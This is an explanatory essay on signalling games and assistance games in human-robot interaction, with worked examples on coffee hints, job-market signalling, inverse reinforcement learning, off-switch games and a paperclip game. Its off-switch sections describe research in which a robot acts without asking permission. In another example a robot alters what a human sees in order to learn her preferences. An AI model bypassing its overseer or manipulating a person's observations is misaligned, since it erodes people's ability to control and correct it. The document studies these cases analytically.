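# Signalling games in human-robot interaction: how a human's actions tell a learning robot what the human wants

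## Signals, hidden preferences and robots that learn from people

A signalling game models two parties, one of whom knows something the other does not. The informed party acts first, and the other sees that action, draws a conclusion from it and then acts. Each party's payoff can depend on the hidden fact and on both actions. Economists have used such games to explain why workers get degrees, philosophers to explain how words could acquire meaning, and biologists to explain antlers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signaling* entry includes the examples of a tiger that scratches marks high on a tree trunk, which lets other tigers tell that the territory's owner is big, and a college freshman who wears a band's T-shirt hoping to meet people with the same taste.

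Robotics came to signalling games because a robot that helps a person needs to know what she wants, and people are bad at writing that down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which the best policy for a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt is to repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. The alternative is to let the robot work out the person's preference from what she does. But she can see the robot too and may choose her actions with it in mind, in which case the two are playing a signalling game.

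### A hint in the kitchen

A woman comes down to breakfast. A friend staying with her wants to help, and has time either to grind coffee beans or to warm the teapot. He knows she drinks coffee six mornings out of ten and tea the other four. Before he starts, he sees her take the milk out of the fridge.

Game theorists call what she knows and he does not, here the drink she wants, her type. Her action is a signal as soon as he treats it as evidence about her type, whether or not she means it that way. His belief before he sees anything, 0.6 for coffee, is his prior. Suppose he has noticed that she gets the milk out first thing on 90% of coffee mornings and 30% of tea mornings. Bayes' rule then gives his posterior, the belief he should hold once he has seen the action. With θ for the type and a for the action:

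P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) P(θ) / Σ_θ′ P(a | θ′) P(θ′)

The probability that she wants coffee, given that she took out the milk, is (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.66, or about 0.82. If she leaves the milk where it is, the probability drops to 0.06 / 0.34, or about 0.18. His best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given his beliefs and her behaviour. Here, that means grinding beans when he sees milk and warming the pot when he does not. He will be right on 82 mornings in a hundred, compared with 60 if he never looked and always ground beans.

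So far she has simply been getting her breakfast. Now suppose she notices that her friend is using her actions to infer which drink she wants. When she wants tea with milk, she does better to wait until the tea has brewed before fetching the milk, because fetching it early will get her coffee. When she wants black coffee, she does better to fetch the milk early, even though she won't use it. If she does both, she fetches milk early whenever she wants coffee and never when she wants tea, so her friend is always right. Neither of them could then gain by changing policy while the other's stayed the same, so the two policies form an equilibrium. He still uses the same rule to choose his action, but P(a | θ) now describes her strategy rather than her habits, and seeing her fetch the milk early raises his probability that she wants coffee from 0.6 to 1.

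*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives a general definition of equilibrium with three conditions. First, the informed sender uses only signals that maximise her expected payoff given the receiver's responses. Second, the receiver uses only actions that maximise his expected payoff under his posterior. Third, that posterior follows from the prior and the sender's actual strategy by Bayes' rule, wherever the rule applies. If no type of sender ever uses a particular signal, the rule's denominator is zero, and the receiver may believe anything on seeing that signal. This freedom allows many strange equilibria to survive.

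Equilibria differ in how much the receiver learns about the sender's type. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different signal, so the receiver learns the type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal, so he learns nothing. In a partially pooling equilibrium, some types share a signal and others do not, so he learns only which group the type belongs to.

### Lewis's game

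In the kitchen example, milk had some connection with coffee before anyone thought about signals. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis asked what happens when a signal has no such connection with its meaning. One of his illustrations was the lantern code of the American Revolution, in which two lanterns meant that the redcoats were coming by sea, even though two lanterns don't resemble the sea.

Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, describes the game that Lewis built for such cases. Chance picks a state of the world, which plays the part of the type. The sender sees it and sends a signal; the receiver sees only the signal and picks an act. Exactly one act is right for each state, and both players get the same payoff. In the smallest version there are two equally likely types, θ1 and θ2, two signals, A and B, and two acts, 1 and 2. Both players get 1 if the number of the act matches that of the type,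 and 0 otherwise. Each player has four strategies, and Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, works out the expected payoff of every combination:

| Sender | Act 1 on A, act 2 on B | Act 2 on A, act 1 on B | Always act 1 | Always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for θ1, B for θ2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B for θ1, A for θ2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
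| Always B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two cells that pay 1 are the perfect codes, which Lewis called signalling systems. Both are separating equilibria, and strict ones: a player who departs from the code alone loses by it. The four cells at the bottom right are pooling equilibria. They pay only a half, but they hold together, because a receiver who ignores signals gives the sender no reason to vary them, and a sender who never varies her signal gives the receiver nothing to respond to. (With a prior of 0.7 on θ1 the receiver would always choose act 1, and pooling would pay 0.7. The less there is to find out, the less a missing code costs.)

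In the cells with a payoff of 0, which are not equilibria, the signal identifies the type perfectly but the receiver takes the wrong action every time. Skyrms uses this case to distinguish how much information a signal carries from whether communication succeeds.

Partial pooling needs at least three types. *Communication and Representation* (2020) describes a sender who does not distinguish between some states but sends a unique signal in others. Skyrms gives an example with three equally likely states, three acts and only two signals, where the sender sends A only in θ1 and B in both θ2 and θ3. When the receiver gets B, it has to guess between θ2 and θ3. The pair succeed two times in three, the best possible with two signals, while complete pooling would succeed one time in three.

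Bayes' rule shows why A and B mean nothing until the players have settled on a code. Suppose the receiver is sure that the sender is using one of the two perfect codes, and gives probability q to the code in which A stands for θ1. Then P(A | θ1) = q and P(A | θ2) = 1 − q, and since the types are equally likely, his posterior for θ1 after seeing A is

(q × ½) / (q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½) = q.

The receiver is exactly as sure of the type as he is of the code. If he thinks both codes are equally likely (q = ½), the signal doesn't change his belief about the type, even though the sender has signalled it truthfully in a code that would work if he knew it. Nothing in the game gives him a reason to move q away from ½, because, as Skyrms points out, swapping the two signals in both players' strategies turns one code into the other and leaves every payoff unchanged.

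Lewis called a settled code a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines this as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem, like driving on the right. It is arbitrary because another solution would have worked as well, and self-perpetuating because nobody gains by being the only one to abandon it. Simple learners do reach conventions by trial and error. To explain how people reach them, Lewis himself relied partly on salience, the tendency of one solution to stand out. His example was a scarecrow placed up to its chest in quicksand as a warning. Huttegger objects that this assumes some of what it should explain, since a passer-by must already understand that the scarecrow stands for a person.

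### Signals that cost something

Lewis's players want the same thing, but job applicants and employers do not. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer could learn anything from applicants who all want the higher wage. In his example, the employer cannot tell workers with productivity 1 from workers with productivity 2. Schooling does not raise productivity, but y units of it cost a less productive worker y and a more productive worker only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else.

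A worker in the first group gets no schooling if 1 > 2 − y*, and a worker in the second group gets schooling if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both inequalities hold for any y* between 1 and 2, and the employer's beliefs are then confirmed. At y* = 1.5, the less productive worker would net 0.5 with schooling and 1 without it, while the more productive worker nets 1.25 with schooling. Schooling is an informative signal because it costs the less productive workers more. If it cost both groups the same, Spence argues, both would get the same amount and the employer could not distinguish them.

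Without any signalling, everyone would earn the average product. If the groups are equal in size, this is 1.5, and every worker would be better off than with signalling. There are also pooling equilibria, including one in which everybody goes to school and the employer learns nothing. With equal groups, this happens when the employer assumes that anyone with less than y* of schooling is unproductive and y* is under 0.5, because even the less productive worker then prefers 1.5 − y* to a wage of 1.

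Cheap talk is the opposite extreme, where payoffs do not depend on the signal. An applicant who could simply announce that he was productive would do so whatever his type, and the employer would ignore him. Sobel points out that cheap talk can work only if different types of sender want different responses from the receiver. Lewis's game meets this condition, since a sender of type θ1 wants act 1 and a sender of type θ2 wants act 2. Communication can still fail in such a game. Sobel shows that any cheap-talk game with an equilibrium also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which nobody conveys anything, even when the players' interests are identical.

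A person's action in front of a robot fits neither model well, because it does its ordinary work and informs the robot at the same time. Taking out the milk requires effort, unlike choosing between lanterns, but it also has a direct use that schooling lacks in Spence's model, since it puts milk on the table. The human and the robot also want the same outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build this into their formal game, now usually called an assistance game, by giving the robot the human's reward as its payoff. The human therefore has no motive to mislead the robot, and the game needs no signalling cost to deter lying.

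The penalty for sending a signal matters here for a different reason, which is that it makes some codes better than others. In the kitchen example, suppose the right drink is worth 1 to both friends, minus 0.2 whenever she handles the milk against her inclination. If early milk means coffee, she goes against her inclination on 18% of mornings and the pair average 0.964. If early milk means tea, she does so on 82% of mornings and they average 0.836. This backward code is still an equilibrium, because if her friend reads early milk as tea, she loses less by going along with him than by getting the wrong drink. But the two codes are no longer equally good, as they were in Lewis's game, so a newcomer who assumed only that she wanted a decent breakfast would guess the better one.

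### Inferring a preference from behaviour

That assumption, that a person's behaviour serves her own ends, is the basis of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. IRL starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward. If ξ is the course of action that the robot has observed, and R(ξ; θ) the total reward it would bring a person with preference θ, the task is to find a θ for which

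ξ ∈ argmax_ξ′ R(ξ′; θ).

In words, her action must be the best one available to her, given θ. Usually many values of θ meet this condition. For example, a θ that makes her indifferent to everything meets it whatever she does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that early methods selected one candidate by a rule of thumb, such as choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

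The condition is also brittle, because people make mistakes, and a single one can rule out the true θ. The usual remedy is to treat the person as Boltzmann-rational, so that better actions are likelier but not certain:

P(a | θ) = exp(β Q(a; θ)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q(a′; θ))

Here Q(a; θ) is the value of action a to a person with preference θ, and β is a number that the modeller chooses. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows her chance of making a mistake approaches zero. The formula supplies the likelihoods for Bayes' rule, which the friend got by counting mornings. At β = 1 it reproduces his counts almost exactly if early milk is worth 2.2 more than no milk on a coffee morning and 0.85 less on a tea morning. How much the robot concludes from the same glimpse of the milk depends on β. The posterior for coffee stays at the prior of 0.6 when β = 0, but rises to 0.82 at β = 1 and about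 0.95 at β = 3.

Both formulas describe someone who acts as if nobody were learning from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this the "demonstration-by-expert" assumption, and argue that a person who knows about the robot has good reason not to act this way. For example, making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. She might do better to show the robot where the spare coffee is, even though this has no immediate benefit for her. In their navigation example, an expert demonstration taught the robot where the highest reward was and little else. An instructive demonstration visited both areas of high reward and gave the robot a better estimate of the whole reward function.

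A robot that keeps the old assumption can still benefit when people violate it. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reports that a standard IRL algorithm estimated the reward better from demonstrations meant to show a task than from demonstrations that merely did the task. But the assumption can also mislead the robot. On the morning when the woman wants black coffee and fetches the milk as a hint, a robot with the Boltzmann model gives coffee a probability of 0.82, although her strategy warrants certainty. If the robot is also learning how she takes her coffee, it will count the hint as evidence that she likes milk in it.

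*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, acknowledges that a person in the cooperative game may give up reward to inform the robot. But it suggests that in more complicated tasks she may find it easier just to do the job nearly as well as she can. To teach optimally, she would have to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task.

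## Writing the interaction as a game

Before a robot can take the friend's place in the kitchen, its designer has to write down what the two friends took for granted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an assistance game by eight elements, listed below with the breakfast example filled in.

| Element | What it is | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Where the milk is; whether there are ground beans or a warm pot |
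| A_H | The human's possible actions | Fetch the milk early, or leave it |
| A_R | The robot's possible actions | Wait, grind beans, or warm the pot |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | Grinding beans produces ground beans |
| Θ | The possible types θ | Coffee or tea, each with or without an inclination to fetch the milk early |
| R | The reward that both players receive, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | 1 for the right drink, minus 0.2 if she goes against her inclination about the milk |
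| P₀ | The prior over starting states and types | Coffee with the inclination 0.54, coffee without 0.06, tea with 0.12, tea without 0.28 |
| γ | The discount, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay | How little she minds waiting |

The game starts by drawing the first state and the human's type, θ, from P₀. Only the human is told θ, but both players know the prior. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and see what the other did. The type stays the same throughout. The robot's policy can depend on all the states and actions so far but not on the rewards, so the robot cannot infer θ from its rewards.

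An optimal pair of policies maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, averaged over the prior. This is the best the human and robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned her type. Every optimal pair is an equilibrium, but some equilibria, like the backward milk code, are not optimal. Since θ is the only private information in the game, finding an optimal pair reduces to a planning problem for a single agent.

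### Why the human teaches

Nothing in the table pays the human for teaching. She has a reason to teach because the robot's later actions earn her rewards, and those actions depend on what it believes about her. Leaving out the robot's current action to keep the formula short, the value to her of action a is

Q(a; θ) = R(s, a; θ) + γ V(s′, b_a; θ),

where b_a is the robot's belief after it has seen a, and V is the reward she can expect from the next state s′ onwards, given that belief. An expert demonstration maximises only the first term.

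Suppose she wants coffee but doesn't feel like fetching the milk. If she fetches it, she loses 0.2 now, and one step later the robot grinds the beans, which is worth γ. If she leaves the milk, she loses nothing and gets tea. So she fetches the milk as a hint whenever γ is above 0.2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the assistance game with research on optimal teaching, where the goal is efficient learning. In the game, the human teaches only as far as it improves what the robot does. If the robot has only one kind of tea to serve, for example, she has no reason to show it which kind she likes best. They also contrast the game with an earlier model of a helpful robot that treats the human as part of the environment. Such a robot can still infer her goal, but the model leaves out her incentive to teach.

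### The two-phase version

Much robot learning follows a simpler pattern, where a person demonstrates a task and the robot later does it alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as an *apprenticeship* game, in which the human and the robot take turns acting during a learning phase and the robot then acts alone during a deployment phase.

In the shortest version of the game, the human acts once and then the robot acts once, as in the kitchen example and the paper's example of a person and a robot who make paperclips and staples. This version is a signalling game in which both players have the same payoff.

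The robot gets no more evidence about θ during deployment, so it gains nothing from experiments or questions. Its best policy maximises the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by its belief. The learning phase is important because the human cannot correct a misunderstanding later.

### What the modeller decides

The definition leaves several decisions to the modeller, including the order of play. If the human moves first, her action can inform the robot's. If both move once and at the same time, the robot can't use her action to choose its own. If the robot moves first, it can decide what to find out, for example by offering her a choice.

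The designer also decides which preferences are possible. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a preference with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the human does. If the designer left hot chocolate out of Θ, a robot that watched the human heat milk and stir in cocoa would have to conclude that she wanted coffee or tea. A fixed θ also rules out the possibility that she changes her mind. A larger set of types avoids some of these mistakes, but the robot needs more evidence to tell the types apart.

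The assumption of a common prior matters because the human has to predict how the robot will respond to her. Suppose the robot still interprets her fetching milk according to her old habits. She expects it to start with a probability of 0.6 that she wants coffee, so she fetches the milk as a hint, thinking that will be enough to get her coffee. But if the robot comes from a household that drinks coffee one morning in five, it starts at 0.2, and the hint raises the probability to only 0.43. The robot therefore warms the teapot. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, assume a common prior but concede that it is unlikely to hold in real applications.

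Models of communication also differ in what a signal costs. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theoretical work on direct communication into two approaches. In the first, people can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify what they disclose. The second, which includes Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), treats messages as cheap talk. Actions in front of a robot have features of both. A person can fetch milk she doesn't want, but she can't show the robot where the spare coffee is if there isn't any.

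### When interests differ

The game's largest assumption is that the human and the robot share a reward. Crawford and Sobel studied signalling without a shared reward, and one version of their model is easy to solve by hand. The type θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender knows θ and sends a message, which does not directly affect either player's loss. The receiver then picks a number y. The receiver loses (y − θ)² and the sender loses (y − θ − b)². The receiver's ideal y is therefore θ, while the sender's is θ + b, where b is the sender's bias.

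In a hypothetical office, a robot can set each room anywhere from 16 to 26 °C. The robot serves the employer, who pays for the heating and wants every room half a degree cooler than its occupant would like. Only the occupant knows what temperature she would like. Half a degree is 0.05 of the ten-degree range, so b is 0.05. If the robot took requests at face value, every occupant would ask for half a degree more than the employer wanted, so a code that reveals θ exactly cannot be an equilibrium.

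Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium the sender reports, in effect, only which of several intervals contains θ. With quadratic losses, the receiver's best response to such a report is the middle of the interval. A sender whose type lies exactly on the boundary t_i between two intervals must be indifferent between the two reports, so her ideal point lies halfway between the two midpoints:

t_i + b = ½ [ (t_{i−1} + t_i)/2 + (t_i + t_{i+1})/2 ].

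This rearranges to

t_{i+1} − t_i = (t_i − t_{i−1}) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has length L, then N intervals fill the range from 0 to 1 when NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. Since L has to be positive, N messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.05 the left-hand side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the occupants can distinguish at most three levels. The boundaries fall at 2/15 and 7/15, or 17.3 and 20.7 °C. The robot sets the room to 16.7, 19.0 or 23.3 °C, depending on the report. An occupant on the lower boundary would like 17.8 °C, halfway between 16.7 and 19.0. An occupant well below that boundary who claimed to be in the middle group would get a room too hot even for her.

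Equilibria with fewer messages exist too, down to the babbling one. The receiver's expected loss is about 0.083 with no information, 0.023 with two messages and 0.016 with three. The sender's is always b² (here 0.0025) higher, so before she knows her type she too prefers three messages. Crawford and Sobel prove under more general assumptions that both players are better off in the equilibrium with the most intervals, and that the receiver does better there as the two sets of preferences become more similar. In the uniform case, seven messages are possible at b = 0.01, and at b = 0.25 or more nothing gets through. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such interval equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

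Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an AI system, unlike an employee, has no desires, so any misalignment comes from its ignorance of the person's reward. But this holds only if the designer gives the robot that person's reward, and often somebody else has a claim on the robot. The office robot's employer has a claim because it pays the bill. A household robot may have to weigh the wishes of several people, each of whom does better by overstating hers. An assistant that helps a shop decide on refunds will hear from customers who want the money whether or not the product is faulty. In such cases, a robot that assumes a shared reward takes exaggerations literally.

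### The off-switch problem as a signalling game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the robot moves first. It can carry out a planned action without asking, switch itself off, or wait for the human to either switch it off or let it go ahead. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 3 or −2 to her, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once has an average value of 0.5, but waiting has an average value of 1.5, because she will stop the robot when the action is harmful. If she is rational and knows what she wants, the robot never does worse by waiting.

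In this game the robot hears from the human only after it has decided whether to wait. Benavoli and colleagues add an earlier stage in which she tells it something about her preferences. Her type is a utility function together with the random errors she makes when she compares options. Her message is a set of choices. In their example, about how much butter to put in a risotto, these include choosing 6.5 units over 3.5 and 7 over 5. The robot starts with a probability distribution over utility functions and updates it on these choices. It then considers a new recipe x when the human already has a recipe o, and it can implement x, do nothing, or defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues call this a "modified" signalling game because she makes one more choice if the robot defers.

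How much is it worth to defer? Let the robot's belief about the advantage of x over o be a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and let the human's judgement of each option contain normal noise with standard deviation σ. Benavoli and colleagues' formula for the expected gain over o then simplifies to

μ Φ(μ/τ) + (s²/τ) φ(μ/τ), with τ² = s² + 2σ²,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. Take μ = 0.5 and s = 1. Implementing x at once gains 0.5. Deferring gains 0.70 if the human makes no errors, 0.53 if σ = 1, and only 0.41 if σ = 2, at which point the robot does better to go ahead without her. If the robot were certain that the advantage was 0.5, deferring to a human with σ = 1 would gain just 0.32, because all she could contribute would be mistakes.

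These numbers illustrate the paper's main result. If the human is rational, deferring is always among the best options. If she makes errors, the robot defers only if it is uncertain about her utility and her errors are not too large. Deferring is less attractive when exchanging messages lowers the payoff. With the error-free human in the example, the robot should consult her only if the extra exchange lowers the payoff by less than 0.2. A robot with no uncertainty never consults her if the exchange lowers the payoff at all.

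Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred, while robots that approximated the whole posterior sometimes did. The simulations illustrate the theorem more than they test it. The researchers treat a failure to defer as disabling the off switch, which is a strong description of a robot that only acts without asking.

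The human can also send the message "I can't choose". Benavoli and colleagues let her return both options when the difference between them is too small for her to notice, or when she has several standards that disagree. Their *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives an example in which one option scores 9.1 and 8.9 on two standards and another scores 9.5 and 3.1, so neither is better on both. If the robot forces her to pick one, she may pick at random and reverse her choice the next time. The robot will then treat her as someone who makes errors and, by the earlier result, should defer to her less. Developers of language models usually collect human preferences through forced choices like this.

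The formulation therefore covers imperfect humans, rich sets of preferences and the learning methods that a real system might use. It leaves out most of the signalling, because each type can send only the honest message and the human never chooses what to tell the robot. Benavoli and colleagues defend this with a proposition that honesty is her best policy except in some cases of random error. The proposition is easy to see for a rational human when messages carry no penalty, since the robot will defer whatever she says and she will then pick the better recipe. But then her message doesn't affect the outcome. If consultation carries a penalty, she might do better to overstate a mild preference so that the robot goes ahead without asking. The model also has only one round, so she cannot build up a way of communicating with the robot over time.

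### When each side sees only part of the situation

In the original assistance game, both players see the whole state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. It adds a set of possible observations for each player and a probability distribution over pairs of observations, which depends on the new state and both players' actions. The robot can therefore know things that the human does not, so its actions can be signals to her.

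This changes the answer to the off-switch problem even if the human is perfectly rational. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of a robot that has some code for deleting files on a woman's computer. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The robot knows only whether the code is of the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays:

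| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the robot always waits for permission, the woman has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. Running it has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. Their overall average is 1. They do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The average payoff is then 1 for legacy code and 2.5 for modern code, since she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The overall average is 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well, so even a robot that shares her goals completely will sometimes run code without asking her.

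Since the robot waits only when the code is modern, she can tell which kind it has from whether it waits. Garber and colleagues call this implicit communication. She would make the same decisions here without that inference, and Garber and colleagues show that a robot can have reason to bypass even a human who never infers anything from its decision to wait. If the robot could tell her which code it had, it could always defer, and the two of them would get 2.

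The robot can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to the human's, as in the original off-switch game. Between this case and the opposite one, more information does not reliably lead to more deference. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the robot defers less after the human becomes better informed. In another of their games, letting the robot send one extra message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

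Emmons and colleagues consider a robot that can also control what the human sees. In one of their examples, a robot watches a woman choose between two computers. It will later have to book a computer for her, so it needs to know whether she prefers machines built around graphics processors or ordinary ones. She cares a lot about the type of processor, but both of today's machines have ordinary processors and differ only in the manufacturer, which she hardly cares about. If she takes the one she likes better, the robot learns nothing about which type of processor she prefers.

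It would be optimal for the two to agree on a code in which choosing the first computer means "graphics" and choosing the second means "ordinary". But she would have to act against her immediate preference to follow a convention that nobody has established. Emmons and colleagues think it more plausible that she will just choose the computer she likes. Then the robot's best response is to make one of the machines look as if it had graphics processors, and see which she picks. They prove that the robot has no need to do this if both sides can send free and unlimited messages. They add that in practice messages take time and effort, and people and AI systems sometimes misunderstand each other.

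## Solving a small game by hand

The paperclip game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the human and the robot each act once, is simple enough to solve completely by hand. The solution gives the exact point at which the human does better by no longer acting like an expert.

The human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, so if θ is 0.2, she values a staple four times as highly as a paperclip. She knows θ, while the robot knows only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. She makes two items. The robot sees what they are and then makes a much larger batch of its own. Both players receive the value of everything the two of them have made. With each batch written as (paperclips, staples), the options are:

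| Human's batch | Value | Robot's batch | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 2(1 − θ) | (0, 90) | 90(1 − θ) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (50, 50) | 50 |
| (2, 0) | 2θ | (90, 0) | 90θ |

The human makes two items whatever she chooses, so a mixed batch is never worth more to her than two of the item she prefers. The robot makes 100 items if it mixes but only 90 if it specialises. The ten extra items outweigh a slight preference, so the robot should mix when she is nearly indifferent between paperclips and staples. But if she considers only the value of her own two items, her choice will show which item she prefers but not how strongly. To tell the robot that she is nearly indifferent, she has to make something she wouldn't otherwise make.

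### Acting on the mean

It is easiest to solve the game backwards, starting with the robot. By the time it acts, it has seen the human's batch and has some belief about θ. Call the mean of that belief m. If the robot makes p paperclips and q staples, the expected value of its batch is

E[θp + (1 − θ)q] = mp + (1 − m)q.

The robot chooses p and q, so only θ is uncertain. The expression depends only on the mean of the robot's belief about θ. A robot that is certain θ is 0.25 should therefore make the same batch as a robot that thinks θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5.

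Ninety staples are better than 50 of each when 90(1 − m) > 50, which means m < 4/9. Ninety paperclips are better when m > 5/9. In between, the robot should make 50 of each.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. When the robot sees two staples, its posterior over θ is uniform between 0 and 1/3, so it acts as though θ were 1/6 and makes 90 staples.

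The same result holds for much longer tasks. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove it for any Markov decision problem, the standard model of a task with many steps, in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. Their proof rests on the fact that, for a fixed policy π, the value of starting in state s is a weighted sum of the rewards in all the states:

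V^π(s, R) = w(s, π) · R.

Each weight is the expected number of visits to a state, with later visits discounted. The weights depend on the policy and on how the world works, but not on the rewards. Averaging over the robot's belief about R therefore gives

E[V^π(s, R)] = w(s, π) · E[R],

so the policy that is best for the average reward function is also best on average over the possible reward functions. (Ramachandran and Amir claim the result for many ways of combining losses across starting states. Their argument covers the plain sum and the case of a single starting state, which is all that the paperclip game needs.)

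The proof assumes that the robot learns nothing more about the reward while it works. If the human could stop the robot after ten staples, the spread of its belief would matter as well as the mean, because a more uncertain robot would gain more from starting cautiously and watching her.

The robot also has to average the reward. This is the same as averaging θ only when the reward is linear in θ, as it is here. If a paperclip were worth θ² instead, and the robot thought θ was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, a paperclip's average value would be 1/12, or about 0.083, while squaring the average θ would give 0.0625.

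A robot that acts on the single most probable preference can choose badly. Ramachandran and Amir note that the posterior in such problems typically has several peaks, so the highest one may represent it poorly. In the paperclip game, the posterior can have no peak. A robot that thinks θ is equally likely to be anywhere below 0.5 has no reason to guess 0.1 rather than 0.49. If it guessed 0.49, it would make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, worth 50, whereas 90 staples would be worth 67.5 on average.

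### Starting from an expert

If the human gives an expert demonstration, she makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 all three batches are worth 1, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she makes one of each.

The robot's best response follows from the posterior means:

- After two staples, θ is uniform between 0 and 0.5 and its mean is 0.25. Ninety staples are worth 67.5 on average, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 22.5, so the robot makes 90 staples.
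- After two paperclips, the mean is 0.75 and the robot makes 90 paperclips.
- After one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5. Specialising would be worth 45, so it makes 50 of each.

The robot's policy is therefore to make a large batch of whatever the human made. This looks like imitation, but the robot chose it by inferring her preference and then considering what it could produce. With different production options, it might have made something she had not made.

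### The human's best response

Now suppose that the human knows how the robot will respond. Her choice of two items decides the robot's batch as well as her own, so in effect she is choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each, and 92 paperclips. Their values to her are

92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ.

She is indifferent between 92 staples and the mixture when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. She is indifferent between 92 paperclips and the mixture when 92θ = 51, which gives θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Her best response is to make two staples below the lower threshold, two paperclips above the upper one, and one of each in between. The range in between contains about 11% of the possible types, whereas an expert makes one of each only at a single value of θ.

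In the lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019) works out the case of θ = 0.49 in dollars. Two staples are worth $1.02 to the human, one of each is worth $1.00, and two paperclips are worth $0.98. An expert would make two staples, and the robot would follow with 90 more staples, worth $45.90, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up $0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth $50.00, which is $4.10 more than the 90 staples. The total is then $51.00.

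She gains so much more than she loses by signalling that she would do it even if she cared very little about the future. With a discount factor γ on the robot's output, she still prefers to signal when 4.1γ > 0.02, which holds for any γ above about 0.005.

Closer to the thresholds, the trade gets worse. At θ = 0.445, for example, 50 of each from the robot would be worth 0.05 more to her than 90 staples. But to get them, she would have to make one of each herself, which is worth 0.11 less to her than two staples. So she makes two staples, and the robot responds by making 90 staples. As in the general game, she teaches the robot only to the extent that the benefit to her outweighs the loss.

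The human's new policy changes what the robot should infer from her actions, so the robot's policy may no longer be a best response. If she makes two staples, the robot now believes that θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 41/92, with a mean of 41/184, or about 0.22. This is still well below 4/9, so the robot still makes 90 staples, which are worth about 70 on average. By symmetry, it still makes 90 paperclips if she makes two paperclips. If she makes one of each, θ is uniform between 41/92 and 51/92, with a mean of 0.5, so making 50 of each is still better than making 90 of either. The robot has no reason to change its policy, so the human has no reason to change hers again. The two policies therefore form an equilibrium, reached after the human changed her policy once.

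The equilibrium is partially pooling because each of the three batches corresponds to a range of types. The robot never learns θ exactly, but it does not need to for this one decision.

### Misreading the mixed batch

An observer who assumes expert behaviour will misunderstand the human when she makes one paperclip and one staple. Only an expert with θ = 0.5 would do that, so he concludes that she values the two exactly equally. In fact θ could be anywhere between 0.446 and 0.554. The observer would therefore miss the preference that the woman in Russell's example has.

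In the paperclip game, the mistake does no harm, because the mean is 0.5 on either reading and the robot makes the same batch. It does harm when the robot uses its belief for another task. Suppose its next job is to make either 1,000 staples or 1,000 paperclips, and it can first ask her which she would prefer. A robot that is certain θ is 0.5 expects either batch to be worth 500, so it has no reason to ask. A robot that understood her signal knows that θ is on average 0.027 above or below 0.5. It expects the batch she chooses to be worth about 527, so it should ask unless asking would reduce that value by more than 27.

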